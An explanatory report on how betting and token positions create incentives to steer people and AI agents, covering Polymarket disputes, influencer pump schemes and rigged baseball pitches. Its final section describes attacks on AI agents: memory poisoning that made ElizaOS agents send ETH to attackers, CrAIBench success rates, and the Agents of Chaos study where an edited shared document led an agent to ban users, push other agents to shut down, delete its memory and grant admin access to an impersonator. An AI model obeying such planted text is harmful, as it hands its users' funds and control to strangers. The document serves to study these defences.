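In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the alias "AlphaRaccoon". Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly consulted Google's "Year in Search" data before it was published and bet on who would be the most searched-for people of 2025. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket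 Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

The case is about search trends, not plans for an AI model, but it shows that an anonymous account doesn't always protect its owner. Months earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* had noted that AlphaRaccoon got 22 of 23 such questions right and was almost certainly a Google insider, but that there seemed to be no good way to find out who it was.

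Astral Codex Ten also partly defends insider trading because it makes the price more informative for everyone else, even though it hurts other traders. That defence doesn't cover insiders who can also affect the outcome, such as an engineer with a bet on a release date. Suppose the engineer has bought 20,000 No contracts, at 40 cents each, on a release by Friday. If the engineer reports a fault on Thursday, real or not, and the company waits until Monday, the engineer makes $12,000. A colleague with Yes contracts would have an incentive to approve the release despite a fault that ought to delay it.

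Nobody has alleged that this happened at OpenAI or Google, where the accusations are of misusing information. But the OpenAI dismissal adds evidence that someone inside the principal hierarchy held a market position, and the reports on memecoins mostly lack evidence of positions. It also means that an outsider who wants to pay for a delay, or for advance notice of one, might find somebody at the company who already has a betting account.

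### Bets on what people say and do

At the end of Coinbase's earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong told investors that he had been following the prediction market on what the company would say, and then gave bettors what they wanted by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3". He later called it trolling. Money can't have been the reason, since the market was worth about $50,000 and he had about $10 billion. This is a case of a bet paying because the agent changed its own act, but it doesn't fit the definition of outcome manipulation, because there is no sign that Armstrong held a position or that anyone who did had approached him. It is still one of the clearest cases of a market changing what someone did, since he announced the reason himself. An AI agent that can browse the web could come across bets on itself in the same way.

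An edited war map corrupted the settlement of a Polymarket contract on whether Russian forces would capture Myrnohrad, a small town in Ukraine. The contract's terms relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a well-regarded research group. In November 2025, a few hours before the contract was due to settle, the institute's map changed to show the town as captured, which Astral Codex Ten calls definitely false. Polymarket paid the Yes holders, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the edit was "unapproved" and fired a staff member. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the cheater made around half a million dollars, though nobody has published the trades. The price had been close to zero beforehand. At one cent each, 500,000 contracts would cost $5,000, if a buyer could find that many for sale.

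Some accusations of manipulation are probably wrong. In January 2026 Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, ended a briefing after 64 minutes and 24 seconds. Kalshi traders were betting on whether it would last 65 minutes, and the price of "less than 65" jumped from 2% to 100%. A viral post convinced many people that she had bet on it. Alan Cole, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, replied that she could have won only about $4,000, too little to risk her White House job for. He also argues that markets on such easily controlled events tend to be tiny compared with the wealth of the people who control those events.

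Cole's argument works well for press secretaries and billionaires, but less well when someone other than the famous person can change the result. Someone at the institute could change the Myrnohrad map, and presumably earned far less than a general or a president. The argument works worst for AI agents, which have no salary to lose, and for strangers messaging them, who may lose nothing by trying to influence them.

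A contract on Elon Musk's posting is a useful model for bets on an agent's output. Polymarket traders staked $686,000 on how often he would post in one week, and the favourite was 140 to 164 posts. Each contract covers a range of counts, so most posts don't change which one pays. But if the count is 164 near the deadline, one more post makes the favourite worthless and the next range pay in full. Anyone on X can try to provoke him into posting again. Provoking an AI agent would be easier if its operator had set it to reply to everyone who mentions it.

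People can also bet on AI company executives. Alethea's list of active contracts includes "Anthropic CEO arrested?", and the company warns that markets on named executives can lead to harassment and threats. Alethea sells protection, and its warning is a prediction, not a record of such threats. But traders did pester Steinberger about CLAWD, and someone holding a contract on one person's arrest has something more specific to gain than they did.

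Astral Codex Ten argues that stories like these are misleading. Polymarket settles about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000, so a few are bound to go wrong and people will wrongly suspect others. This is a fair defence of prediction markets as a whole, but most of those markets are on things such as sport, and contracts that depend on what one person or one AI agent does are more exposed to manipulation. Nobody seems to have counted these contracts, so the cases here can't show how often they are manipulated.

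### Who decides a disputed contract

When traders disagree about whether an event happened, a member of staff decides on Kalshi. On Polymarket, holders of a separate crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome.

The voters stake their tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter wants to vote the way the others will. If everyone expects the others to vote for the truth, voting for the truth earns them tokens. Voters also have an incentive to be truthful because UMA is worth more if people trust its verdicts.

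The voters in this arrangement don't have to be neutral. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* describes them as a small group of anonymous token holders with direct financial stakes in the outcomes. Suppose a voter has staked $100,000 of UMA and would forfeit 1% of it, or $1,000, by voting with the losers. The voter also holds 50,000 Yes contracts. If a false Yes vote raises the chance of a Yes settlement by three percentage points, it is worth $1,500, which is more than the penalty, so the voter has a financial reason to cast it even if it will probably lose. The penalty also doesn't deter a group large enough to win, because the honest voters then forfeit tokens to the group.

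In the best-documented failure, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States settled as Yes in March 2025 although there was no deal. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result of the $7 million market to one large UMA holder, who cast enough votes to sway it.

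Astral Codex Ten gives a more complicated account, in which a group of Yes holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then pressed voters with the argument that an abandoned February agreement had counted after all. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee appeared and said the answer should be No. Voters normally follow the company's opinion, but they had no time to switch. Polymarket didn't want to be seen losing a vote, so it changed its opinion to Yes, and the final count was 99% for Yes.

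The two accounts are compatible, as the large holder may have been one of the group or may have supplied the early lead that the others followed. Either way, few of the voters behind the 99% can have thought that Ukraine had signed a deal, but once Yes was clearly going to win, the rules paid them to vote for it.

Other disputes involve genuine ambiguity. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit, and the voters changed sides several times over whether his jacket counted before settling on No. Of the disputed contracts that Astral Codex Ten reviews, it considers only the mineral deal a real breakdown. But ambiguity lets people with positions argue over the outcome. After an attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, payouts on a $115 million contract stalled while traders fought over the timeline to protect their profits,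 according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

The exchange can also change the result by clarifying its rules. One contract paid if Strategy, a company that holds a lot of bitcoin, sold any of it by 31 May 2026. On 1 June Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May, and the price of Yes rose to 81%. Polymarket then posted a clarification that the contract went by the date a sale was confirmed, and the price fell to almost nothing. One trader said he had lost $500,000.

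Two others sued Polymarket in July for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Vigna (2026) writes in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that the suit alleges Polymarket's method of establishing the truth is itself open to manipulation. The traders don't need to prove that anyone influenced Strategy, which did sell the bitcoin.

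Traders on Polymarket staked more than $59 million on whether the company itself would launch its US platform by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November it let in a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as a launch. More than 90% of the UMA tokens in the vote backed Yes, according to a news extract on the link blog skybrian-links, while the company still described the platform on its website as getting "ready for launch". Because Polymarket was both the venue and the agent being bet on, it could have decided the matter by opening the platform to everyone, or influenced the vote by issuing a clarification. An AI company that ran a market on its own releases would be in the same position.

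Voters on the Moltbook contract might have had to judge whether an agent was "associated with Moltbook", whether a filing clearly named it as the plaintiff, and whether the plaintiff was really an AI rather than a person using a bot's name. The terms gave priority to court records but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting", at a time when fake posts about the site were widespread. A voter who held Yes contracts could have found a respectable argument for Yes on each point. The price of 99.9 cents therefore shows that traders expected the contract to settle as Yes, but not that an AI agent sued anyone.

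## Statistical studies and prosecutions: influencers, streamers and athletes

In cases involving AI agents, it is usually unclear who held a position or whether the agent would have acted differently without the pressure. When the agent is a person, a court can sometimes settle both questions. On 7 December 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Emmanuel Clase, a baseball pitcher, of rigging his pitches so that gamblers could profit, according to ABC News' *Cleveland Guardians pitcher Emmanuel Clase found guilty of rigging pitches* (2026). Researchers have also measured how crypto prices moved after thousands of influencers' posts, and analysts have counted the abusive messages that losing bettors send to athletes.

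Some of this evidence concerns influencers who manipulate their followers rather than outsiders who steer an agent. An influencer who holds a token gains by persuading followers to buy it. But the influencer is the target when strangers who hold a token press them to promote it, as happened to Truth Terminal with GOAT. One post can involve both kinds of manipulation. Traders wanted Yegge to write about GAS, he earned fees when he did, and readers who bought the token near its peak lost almost all the money they put in. Price data alone can't separate the two, because a post moves the price in the same way no matter who wanted it written.

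### Prices after an influencer's post

An event study measures how a price moves after an event, such as a post. *The "Musk Effect" in cryptocurrency markets* (Ante, 2022) describes an event study of 47 crypto-related tweets by Elon Musk. A sample like that can show whether one very famous man moves prices, but it provides little evidence about influencers in general.

*The Crypto-influencers* (Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample of about 36,000 tweets by 180 of the most prominent crypto influencers, covering more than 1,600 assets over the two years to December 2022. Prices tended to rise and then fall by more than they had risen. CryptoRank's *Crypto Influencers Exposed* reports an average gain of nearly 2% within two days and a later loss of nearly 7% within a month. If both figures are measured from the day of the tweet, a follower who bought at the end of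 the second day lost almost 9%.

Small tokens did worse. Someone who bought a lesser-known token on the day of the tweet and held it for 30 days lost about 7.9%, according to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, where some of the researchers work. The school's annualised figure, a 62.8% loss, assumes the same loss twelve times in a row. Returns were worse when the influencer claimed to be an expert, and worse still when that influencer had a large following. The researchers used machine learning to sort the tweets and found that the pattern was stronger for positive tweets and recommendations to buy.

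Part of the loss may be due to the steep fall in crypto prices in 2022 rather than to the advice. But a general crash wouldn't explain why tokens recommended by popular self-described experts did worse, unless those experts also chose riskier tokens.

A 2% gain is also too small to cover the fees on Pump.fun, which charges 1.25% to buy a new token and 1.25% to sell it. So an influencer who buys a token, posts about it and sells can't expect to make much from an average post. The profit has to come from unusual posts, like the one that sent RUSSELL up 500%, or from payments and free tokens. Mark Piorkowski, one of the researchers, said that followers could profit from the advice only by selling soon after the tweet, which is often not possible.

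The study shows that following this advice was usually a bad idea, but not why the influencers gave it. Some may have held the tokens, some may have taken money from people who did, and others may have believed what they wrote. Prices alone therefore don't satisfy any of the three parts of the test for manipulation pressure.

### Eight stock promoters and their followers

Prosecutors can look directly for an influencer's trading positions. In December 2022 the US government charged eight men over what it called a $114 million fraud on social media. Together they had more than 1.5 million followers, according to the Houston television station KHOU. They allegedly posted false information about stocks to push the prices up, while hiding their plan to sell their own shares to the people who believed them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Men Indicted 114 Million Securities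 Fraud Scheme Orchestrated Through Social Media*, they also allegedly spread misleading claims in the Discord chatroom of Atlas Trading, an online community for stock traders that they ran and advertised as one of the largest free ones in the world.

A federal court in Texas dismissed the case before trial. It held that the indictment accused the men only of depriving their followers of "potentially valuable economic information", which is not property in the traditional sense. Prosecutors appealed against the ruling as it applied to seven defendants. Bloomberg Law's *Meme Stock Influencers Grilled by Panel in Pump-and-Dump Appeal* (2025) reports that, at the hearing in September 2025, one of the three judges asked whether agreeing with the defence would have far-reaching effects on any market manipulation case against someone outside the company concerned. The defence lawyer said it would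 not.

On 2 October 2025 the appeals court revived the charges, saying that the government had alleged everything it needed to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meme Stock Influencers Face Revived Securities Fraud Charges* (2025). The court did not decide whether the men were guilty, so the method and the $114 million remain allegations.

These promoters allegedly held the shares themselves, so nobody needed to steer them. The closest equivalent would be an operator who buys a token and then instructs their own AI agent to praise it. The case is slightly different when a stranger gets an agent to praise a token, because the agent may repeat the claim without any information about the stranger's plan to sell. The stranger has then deceived the agent, and the agent's followers have read a post that did not come from someone hiding a plan to sell. A prosecutor would have to trace the post back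 to the stranger's message.

### A token named after an influencer

Ansem, the trader who offered to publicise GAS for Yegge, had his own token by the summer of 2026, called The Black Bull and known to traders as ANSEM. Its market value rose from under $100,000 to more than $70 million in two weeks. Jones (2026), in *Ansem's $ANSEM Gamble*, attributes the rise to Ansem's decision to give his creator fees back to the traders who had made him famous. Ansem also predicted that the token would outperform every other coin of its kind. Its market value peaked at $426 million in early July.

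In late November his account at Bullpen, a trading service, began selling tokens, including more than $2 million of ANSEM. *Ansem pauses Discord server after blaming hack for token sales* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the price fell by almost 60% within minutes, while *Ansem denies involvement in $2.57 million wallet drain* (Baird, 2026) reports a fall of 55%. By 30 November the token was worth $17 million, which implies a value of around $40 million before the sale. The token had therefore already lost about 90% of its peak value before the sales from his account began.

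Ansem, whose real name is Zion Thomas, said someone had hacked him. Some traders didn't believe him. One pointed out that an old wallet linked to Thomas had funded the wallet that later received the proceeds. An analyst added that thieves normally move tokens out of a victim's account before selling them. Bullpen, however, said an attacker had gained access through an old system that served Thomas and 18 other early testers. That statement is somewhat credible because it embarrasses the company, but it doesn't explain the link between the wallets unless the attacker also controlled the old wallet.

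Either Thomas made the sale and cashed out at his followers' expense, or a hacker stole the tokens. Holders weren't steering him in either case, although people who owned ANSEM in July clearly had a reason to want him to keep talking about it. Giving up the fees removed one payment for doing so, but he could still profit from any tokens he held.

After the crash, Thomas turned off replies on X and paused his Discord server. A person who appears to help run the server said turning off replies was "necessary" after "relentless attacks, false accusations and misinformation". Many of the messages to Thomas came from people who had already lost money or were accusing him of taking it, unlike the messages Steinberger got while CLAWD was still rising.

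Holders of a token can also pay for acts other than praise, and streamers are easy to pay because viewers can make an offer and watch the response live. Suppose a streamer earns 0.95% of every trade in a token, and viewers promise to buy $200,000 of it if he climbs a crane. He would earn $1,900. The fee comes out of the viewers' money, as a bribe would, but they also get tokens whose price will rise if the climb attracts an audience. The streamer bears the risk of falling, whereas an AI agent that deleted files or published private messages in response to such an offer would endanger its operator and users.

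### Counting abuse from gamblers

Sport has the best counts of hostile messages from bettors. Most of these counts come from Threat Matrix, a monitoring service that the data company Signify Group sells to sports bodies. Its software searches social media for posts that mention a player and flags those that may be abusive, and human analysts then decide which ones are. In 2025 the service covered more than 10,000 tennis players and officials and worked in 57 languages.

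| Sample | Abusive messages | Linked to betting |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, January to October 2024, including Wimbledon and the US Open | about 12,000 | 48% |
| Tennis tours, 2024 season | total not given here | 40% |
| Private abuse that tennis players reported, 2024 | 56 reports | 77% |
| Tennis tours, 2025 season | more than 12,000 | 42% |
| The serious part of that abuse, 2025 | 3,726 | 59% |
| College championships, 2024–25 | 3,916 | 11% |

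The 48% figure comes from eNCA's *'Angry gamblers' behind half of abusive tennis social media posts* (2024), and the other two figures for 2024 come from Sports Illustrated's *WTA & ITF Report*. The women's tennis tour and the International Tennis Federation jointly published the 2025 figures (WTA, 2026).

The 2025 figures imply that gamblers sent about 5,000 of the abusive posts and that about 2,200 of those (44%) were serious, meaning a threat or something comparably bad. Only about 22% of the abusive posts from everyone else were serious. The share of private abuse is higher still, but it is based on reports from only 28 players, who may have reported mainly the messages that frightened them.

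A few people send a large part of this abuse. In 2025, 21% of the abusive messages came from 26 accounts that had each posted more than 30. The tours referred 35 accounts belonging to 12 people to the police. The WTA notes that 89% of the accounts behind serious abuse in 2024 did not reappear in 2025, though some of their owners may have opened new ones.

Signify Group's *Online Abuse in NCAA Championships* gives the full count for US college sport, which the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) governs. The software found 1,332,307 messages that mentioned a monitored account and flagged 65,812 of them. Analysts confirmed 3,916 as abusive. About 430 of the abusive messages concerned betting or match-fixing, which is roughly one in every 3,100 of all the messages found.

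The gap between 42% in tennis and 11% in college sport comes partly from a difference in method. The tennis figures classify abuse by sender, while the college report classifies it by subject. The college report's categories add up to about 100%, so each post seems to have gone into only one, and a losing bettor's racist insult may have been counted under racism rather than betting. The sports also differ. A tennis player competes alone, so a losing bettor has one obvious person to blame, and tennis matches run almost all year.

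### Anger after a bet and pressure before one

These counts are weak evidence of attempts to manipulate outcomes, because most of the messages probably came too late to affect the bet. OutKick's *College Athletes Are Abuse Victims From 'Angry Bettors'* quotes Signify's definition of angry bettors as people who send intrusive messages because "match events and results" contradicted their predictions. By that definition, the bet has usually been lost before the message is sent, so a threat can't change the result. A message telling a player to lose tomorrow's match would be an attempt at manipulation, but the published figures don't separate such messages from the rest.

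Abuse can still affect later performances. In February 2026, the NCAA (2026) surveyed 7,493 athletes at top-division colleges, and 9% said fans had abused them over betting losses, online or in person. Among men's basketball players the figure was 46%, though only 104 of them took part. In an earlier survey, which asked only about abuse on social media in the past year, 36% of men's basketball players reported some, and 29% had interacted with a student on their own campus who had bet on their team (Myers, 2025, *NCAA study finds over one-third of DI men's basketball student-athletes harassed*).

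The 2026 survey asked roughly 560 of the athletes who had experienced abuse how it had affected them. Eleven percent agreed that it had harmed their performance, 48% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Thirteen percent said they concentrated less well. These are the athletes' own impressions, and athletes may be reluctant to admit that strangers can affect them. Only about 13% of those invited answered the survey, so people with strong feelings about abuse may be overrepresented.

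If abuse does make some players perform worse, someone who has bet against a player could gain by sending threats before a match. The player would probably see them, since 77% of the athletes check social media on game day before they compete. This would be an unusual way to steer a player, because the sender wouldn't need the player to agree to anything.

Bookmakers have begun to help identify offenders. In July 2026 the American sportsbook Fanatics became the first betting company to join the Bad Actor Program, which lets betting platforms ban people who abuse athletes online. *NCAA Joins Bad Actor Program Against Bettors Who Abuse Athletes* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the NCAA became the first governing body to join in November. A ban is a sensible penalty because it stops the offender from holding a position. It depends on the platform knowing who its customers are, so it wouldn't work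 against someone who holds a memecoin in an anonymous wallet.

### Rigged pitches

The charges against Clase and Luis Ortiz, who both pitched for the Cleveland Guardians, describe steering much more directly. Bettors can wager on details such as the speed of the next pitch or whether it will miss the strike zone, which a pitcher can control almost completely.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025) alleges that from May 2023 Clase told bettors in advance what he would throw, sometimes during a game, and threw many of the pitches into the dirt to make sure the umpire called them balls. The bettors allegedly won at least $400,000. In June 2025 Ortiz allegedly joined the scheme and agreed to throw one bad pitch in each of two games. The bettors were to pay each man $5,000 for the first pitch and $7,000 for the second, a total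 of $24,000, and allegedly won at least $60,000.

The jury convicted Clase on all four counts, including conspiracy to influence sports contests by bribery. It convicted Ortiz only of conspiracy to launder money and acquitted him of the other three conspiracy charges, according to Associated Press' *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). The bribes for Ortiz's two pitches are therefore allegations, but the amounts give a rough idea of what prosecutors think a rigged pitch costs.

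Clase's conviction is the firmest evidence so far that bets changed what an agent did. Bettors arranged certain pitches with him, and a jury accepted that he threw them to help their bets win. But prosecutors say that he sometimes supplied the money for the bets, including $15,000 in cash for the second of Ortiz's pitches. By then he was closer to a partner in the scheme than to a reluctant target of outside pressure.

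Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026) reports that the case against Clase involved 18 pitches, and that the catcher who received seven of them testified that he had noticed nothing unusual. Pitchers often aim low and wide on purpose, so the pitches alone revealed little. A company that monitors betting flagged two of Ortiz's pitches about two years after Clase's scheme allegedly began. Someone who studied only the agent's actions, and not the bets on them, might never have found the scheme.

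Major League Baseball responded by getting its betting partners to cap wagers on single pitches at $200 and exclude them from combined bets. At even odds, a group that paid $14,000 in bribes for one pitch would now need 70 winning bets at the maximum to recover the money, and it would be hard to place that many without attracting attention. The cap would give much less protection to a contract on an AI agent that anyone can message for free, since a single winning $200 bet would more than cover the cost of the attempt.

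### How AI agents differ from athletes and influencers

Much of the pressure on athletes works through fear and exhaustion. A player who reads threats at night may play badly the next day. A language model starts each conversation unaffected by earlier threats, unless they are in its stored memory or in the text it is given. It also doesn't get tired of refusing. Abuse meant only to hurt therefore has little effect on an AI agent, though a threat might still work if the model treats it as a reason to comply.

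Fear of getting caught also deters people from taking bribes. Clase risked his career, and three of the four charges each carried up to 20 years in prison. He and the bettors had to trust one another, because any of them could have gone to the police. A stranger who sends a message to an AI agent needs no accomplice, and the agent has no career or freedom to lose. Prosecutors can still charge the stranger if they can identify him.

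A less obvious difference is that an AI agent doesn't need money unless its operator creates that need. Lobstar Wilde's task was to turn $50,000 into $1 million, and an agent with a goal like that has a reason to accept payment for a mention or a share of creator fees. An operator can avoid the problem by not giving the agent a financial target, which is not an option with a pitcher or an influencer.

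Steering people is also slow. The bettors had to find a corrupt pitcher, agree on each pitch and, according to the indictment, pay separately for a second pitcher. By contrast, a message that manipulates one AI agent may also manipulate others built on the same model.

An operator can also impose rules that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Baseball's rules forbid players to help gamblers, but Clase could break them because only he decided where to throw the ball. Software between an AI agent and its X account can reject every post that contains a token's name or address, whether it follows the first request or the 3,000th. The agent then can't make an exception for someone who tells it a sad story or offers it a large payment.

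Rules like this work best against acts an agent never needs to perform, and less well against ordinary ones. The pitchers could rig bets on bad pitches because pitchers throw bad pitches in every game, and an AI agent that writes about technology will sometimes say "blockchain" whether or not anyone has bet on it. Blocking the word would stop bettors from getting the agent to say it, but it would also make the agent worse at its job, and anyone who had bet against the word would win.

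People also have to write these rules and keep them in place. Bankr's block on Grok failed because it was left out of a rewrite, and nobody had to bribe or frighten a developer. But an operator who gets the kind of abuse that tennis players get, or an offer like the one Clase accepted, could quickly switch off a rule. The evidence from athletes applies more directly to that operator than to the software.

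## Experiments on steering AI agents and on technical defences

Researchers can measure how often steering works, a rate the economic models do not determine, by running an AI agent on the same task with and without an outsider's text. The success rate depends heavily on where the text ends up. Instructions hidden in a web page now rarely work on the newest models, but in a 2025 test of agents that handle crypto, false records in an agent's memory worked more than half the time on the strongest model. There are detailed cases of slow persuasion by people, but no success rates.

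### Taking money from a live agent

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots managed more than $25 million at the time. They gave one agent an X account and a wallet, then asked it for 0.001 ETH in a public reply. The agent sent the ETH, first on a test network and then with real money.

Next they marked everything from X as data and told the model not to follow any instructions in it. The original request then stopped working. But if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, the agent still paid the attackers, probably because their request looked like something it had just done.

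The researchers found a more powerful attack that used the agent's memory. ElizaOS stores conversations from all users and platforms in one database and shows the model recent parts of it when answering any user. The researchers sent the agent a harmless question on Discord with a made-up record of earlier conversations. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address.

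A token holder who wants an agent to mention or buy the token can use the same route as a thief who wants it to transfer funds. Patlan and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which attackers rewrote agents' character files, which work as standing instructions, to make the agents promote "rug pull" tokens, whose creators sell out and abandon the buyers. The attackers were steering the agents for market gain, though they needed access to the files to do it.

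### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of 166 simulated blockchain tasks with 685 attacks, to measure how often such attacks work. The agent can take 33 kinds of action, modelled on real ElizaOS plugins.

| Area | Tasks | Attacks | Example of a task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 32 | 64 | Withdraw ETH that earlier earned interest | Deposit it instead |
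| Trading | 94 | 470 | Check the price of ETH and place an order | Buy a different token |
| Group votes and digital collectibles | 40 | 151 | Change a vote to "abstain" | Vote for a particular proposal |

After each run, software checks whether the simulated accounts, orders and votes changed as the attacker wanted, so an agent can't pass just by saying that it refused.

The researchers ran the 135 multi-step tasks on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and kept the other 31, which are single-step, for testing a smaller model. In the prompt-injection runs, they placed the attack in material the agent read during the task, inside a message that addressed the model and user by name. This format had worked best in an earlier benchmark. In the memory-injection runs, they put the same core text in a summary of the agent's supposed past actions, without the persuasive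 wrapping.

On Sonnet 3.7, prompt injection almost never worked, but memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time. More capable models resisted both attacks better, but they improved much more against prompt injection. Patlan and colleagues suggest that a false memory is hard to spot because it looks like an instruction the agent has already accepted.

The 55.1% figure is the chance that the agent acts on a false record once the record is in its context. The attacker must also get the agent to store the record and later retrieve it. ElizaOS stores nearly everything, so storage isn't much of an obstacle there. If another agent kept only one message in ten, the same attack would succeed about 5.5% of the time.

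Some of the trading attacks are close to market steering, because they make the agent buy a token it wasn't asked to buy, which would benefit anyone who already held it. If traders could bet on whether the agent will buy the token, and a Yes contract cost five cents, someone with 1,000 contracts could try to steer the agent just by writing a message. By the steering inequality, with a 55% chance of success, they would expect to gain $500 before costs.

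The researchers also compared three sets of standing instructions. The first gave no security advice, the second warned against harmful instructions in memory or tool results, and the third told the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The warnings greatly reduced prompt injection but did much less against memory injection, especially in the voting tasks, where the false records were the most manipulative. Some agents went ahead without explicit confirmation even when their instructions required it.

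### Results for models of late 2026

All four of those models are now old. Developers publish prompt injection results for newer models in system cards, which describe how a model performed in tests before release. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.6% and 2.8% for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

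These are very good results, but they don't show that a determined attacker would fail. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The Gray Swan figure was 2.0% in 15 attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, that is about 0.13% per attempt, and 3,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. But if 2% of the scenarios are easy to break and the rest are impossible, thousands more attempts would barely raise the success rate. The true rate for 3,000 attempts is probably somewhere between 2% and 98%.

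Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it also refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. Requests made openly matter here because an agent that replies to the public has to treat strangers somewhat like users.

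*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on another September system card, says that resistance to indirect injection has improved, but that Mythos 5.1 is relatively prone to accepting claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This could help someone who pretends to speak for an operator. Anthropic has since released a newer pair of models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

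These percentages are not directly comparable with CrAIBench's 55.1%, because the tests differ and the newer figures are for instructions in text the agent reads while working, not for false memories. In its tests of Fable 5, the security company Reco treats poisoned memory as a separate route of attack from user messages and tool output. A model that resists nearly all attacks from hostile web pages might still act on false information stored in its memory.

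### Influence through a shared document

Most benchmarks use attacks written in advance. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers instead spent two weeks improvising attacks on a group of agents that had email accounts, Discord access, lasting memory and few limits on what they could do with their own computers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and the study calls everyone else a non-owner.

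One non-owner gained lasting influence over an agent called Ash by suggesting that they write a constitution for its Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on GitHub, where the non-owner could keep editing it. He later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways, then asked Ash whether it knew what day it was. Ash looked up the holiday and followed its rules. On one holiday, it tried to get other agents to shut down. The non-owner also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people on the list from the server, including researchers in the study. Ash also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

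Ash had agreed to the first version, which gave later versions undue authority. The method was also hard to notice at first, because the harmful rules didn't exist when Ash saved the link. A token holder in the same position could have added a day for praising a token.

Other non-owners used a false identity or guilt. One changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash saw that his account's ID number hadn't changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access.

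The guilt began with a real mistake, a post Ash had published that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as too small. Over more than an hour, Ash removed names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other people. It refused to delete its entire memory file, even when several parties pressed it to. Ash stayed on the server after its owner told it that the server was Ash's own.

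The second episode resembles the pressure on Steinberger from CLAWD traders. Within a conversation, each concession can become the starting point for a new demand. Ash also could not mute anyone. It said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote.

The agents did much better against technical tricks. One refused to follow instructions hidden in an image or in encoded text, and more than 14 variations of a fake administrator's command failed. People using ordinary social skills did more damage than those using disguised code. But Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures exist, not to measure how common they are, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so their results can't be used to estimate *b* in the steering inequality.

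### Planted text outside the laboratory

People also attack agents without an experimenter's encouragement. By one count, there were 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook in its first 72 hours. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that websites were planting instructions in the memories of AI assistants so that the assistants would favour those websites in later conversations.

The Microsoft finding is more relevant to speculative markets. Like token holders, the companies behind the websites wanted repeated favourable mentions to people who don't know why the assistant is making them. The companies gain from sales instead of a rising token, but the assistant's user is misled in the same way. The Moltbook count shows that attempts to manipulate agents begin almost as soon as agents gather in public. It doesn't show how many agents complied, or whether any of the senders held a position.

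### Steering an agent through a price

An outsider can steer an agent that reads market prices by moving those prices, without sending the agent any messages. Many economists expected manipulation of prediction markets to be short-lived, because other traders can profit by correcting a false price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency that they could, at the time, turn into charitable donations.

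In each of 817 markets, researchers randomly chose whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five points or leave it alone. They avoided markets that would have cost more than $2 to move. Immediately after the bets, prices in the raised group were ten points above those in the lowered group, adjusting for earlier differences.

| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
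|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect on prices remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders partly treating the price as information. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance and sees a price of 55% may decide that other people know something, instead of betting against them. A small push is easier to believe than a large one, so prices might have corrected much faster after 30-point pushes.

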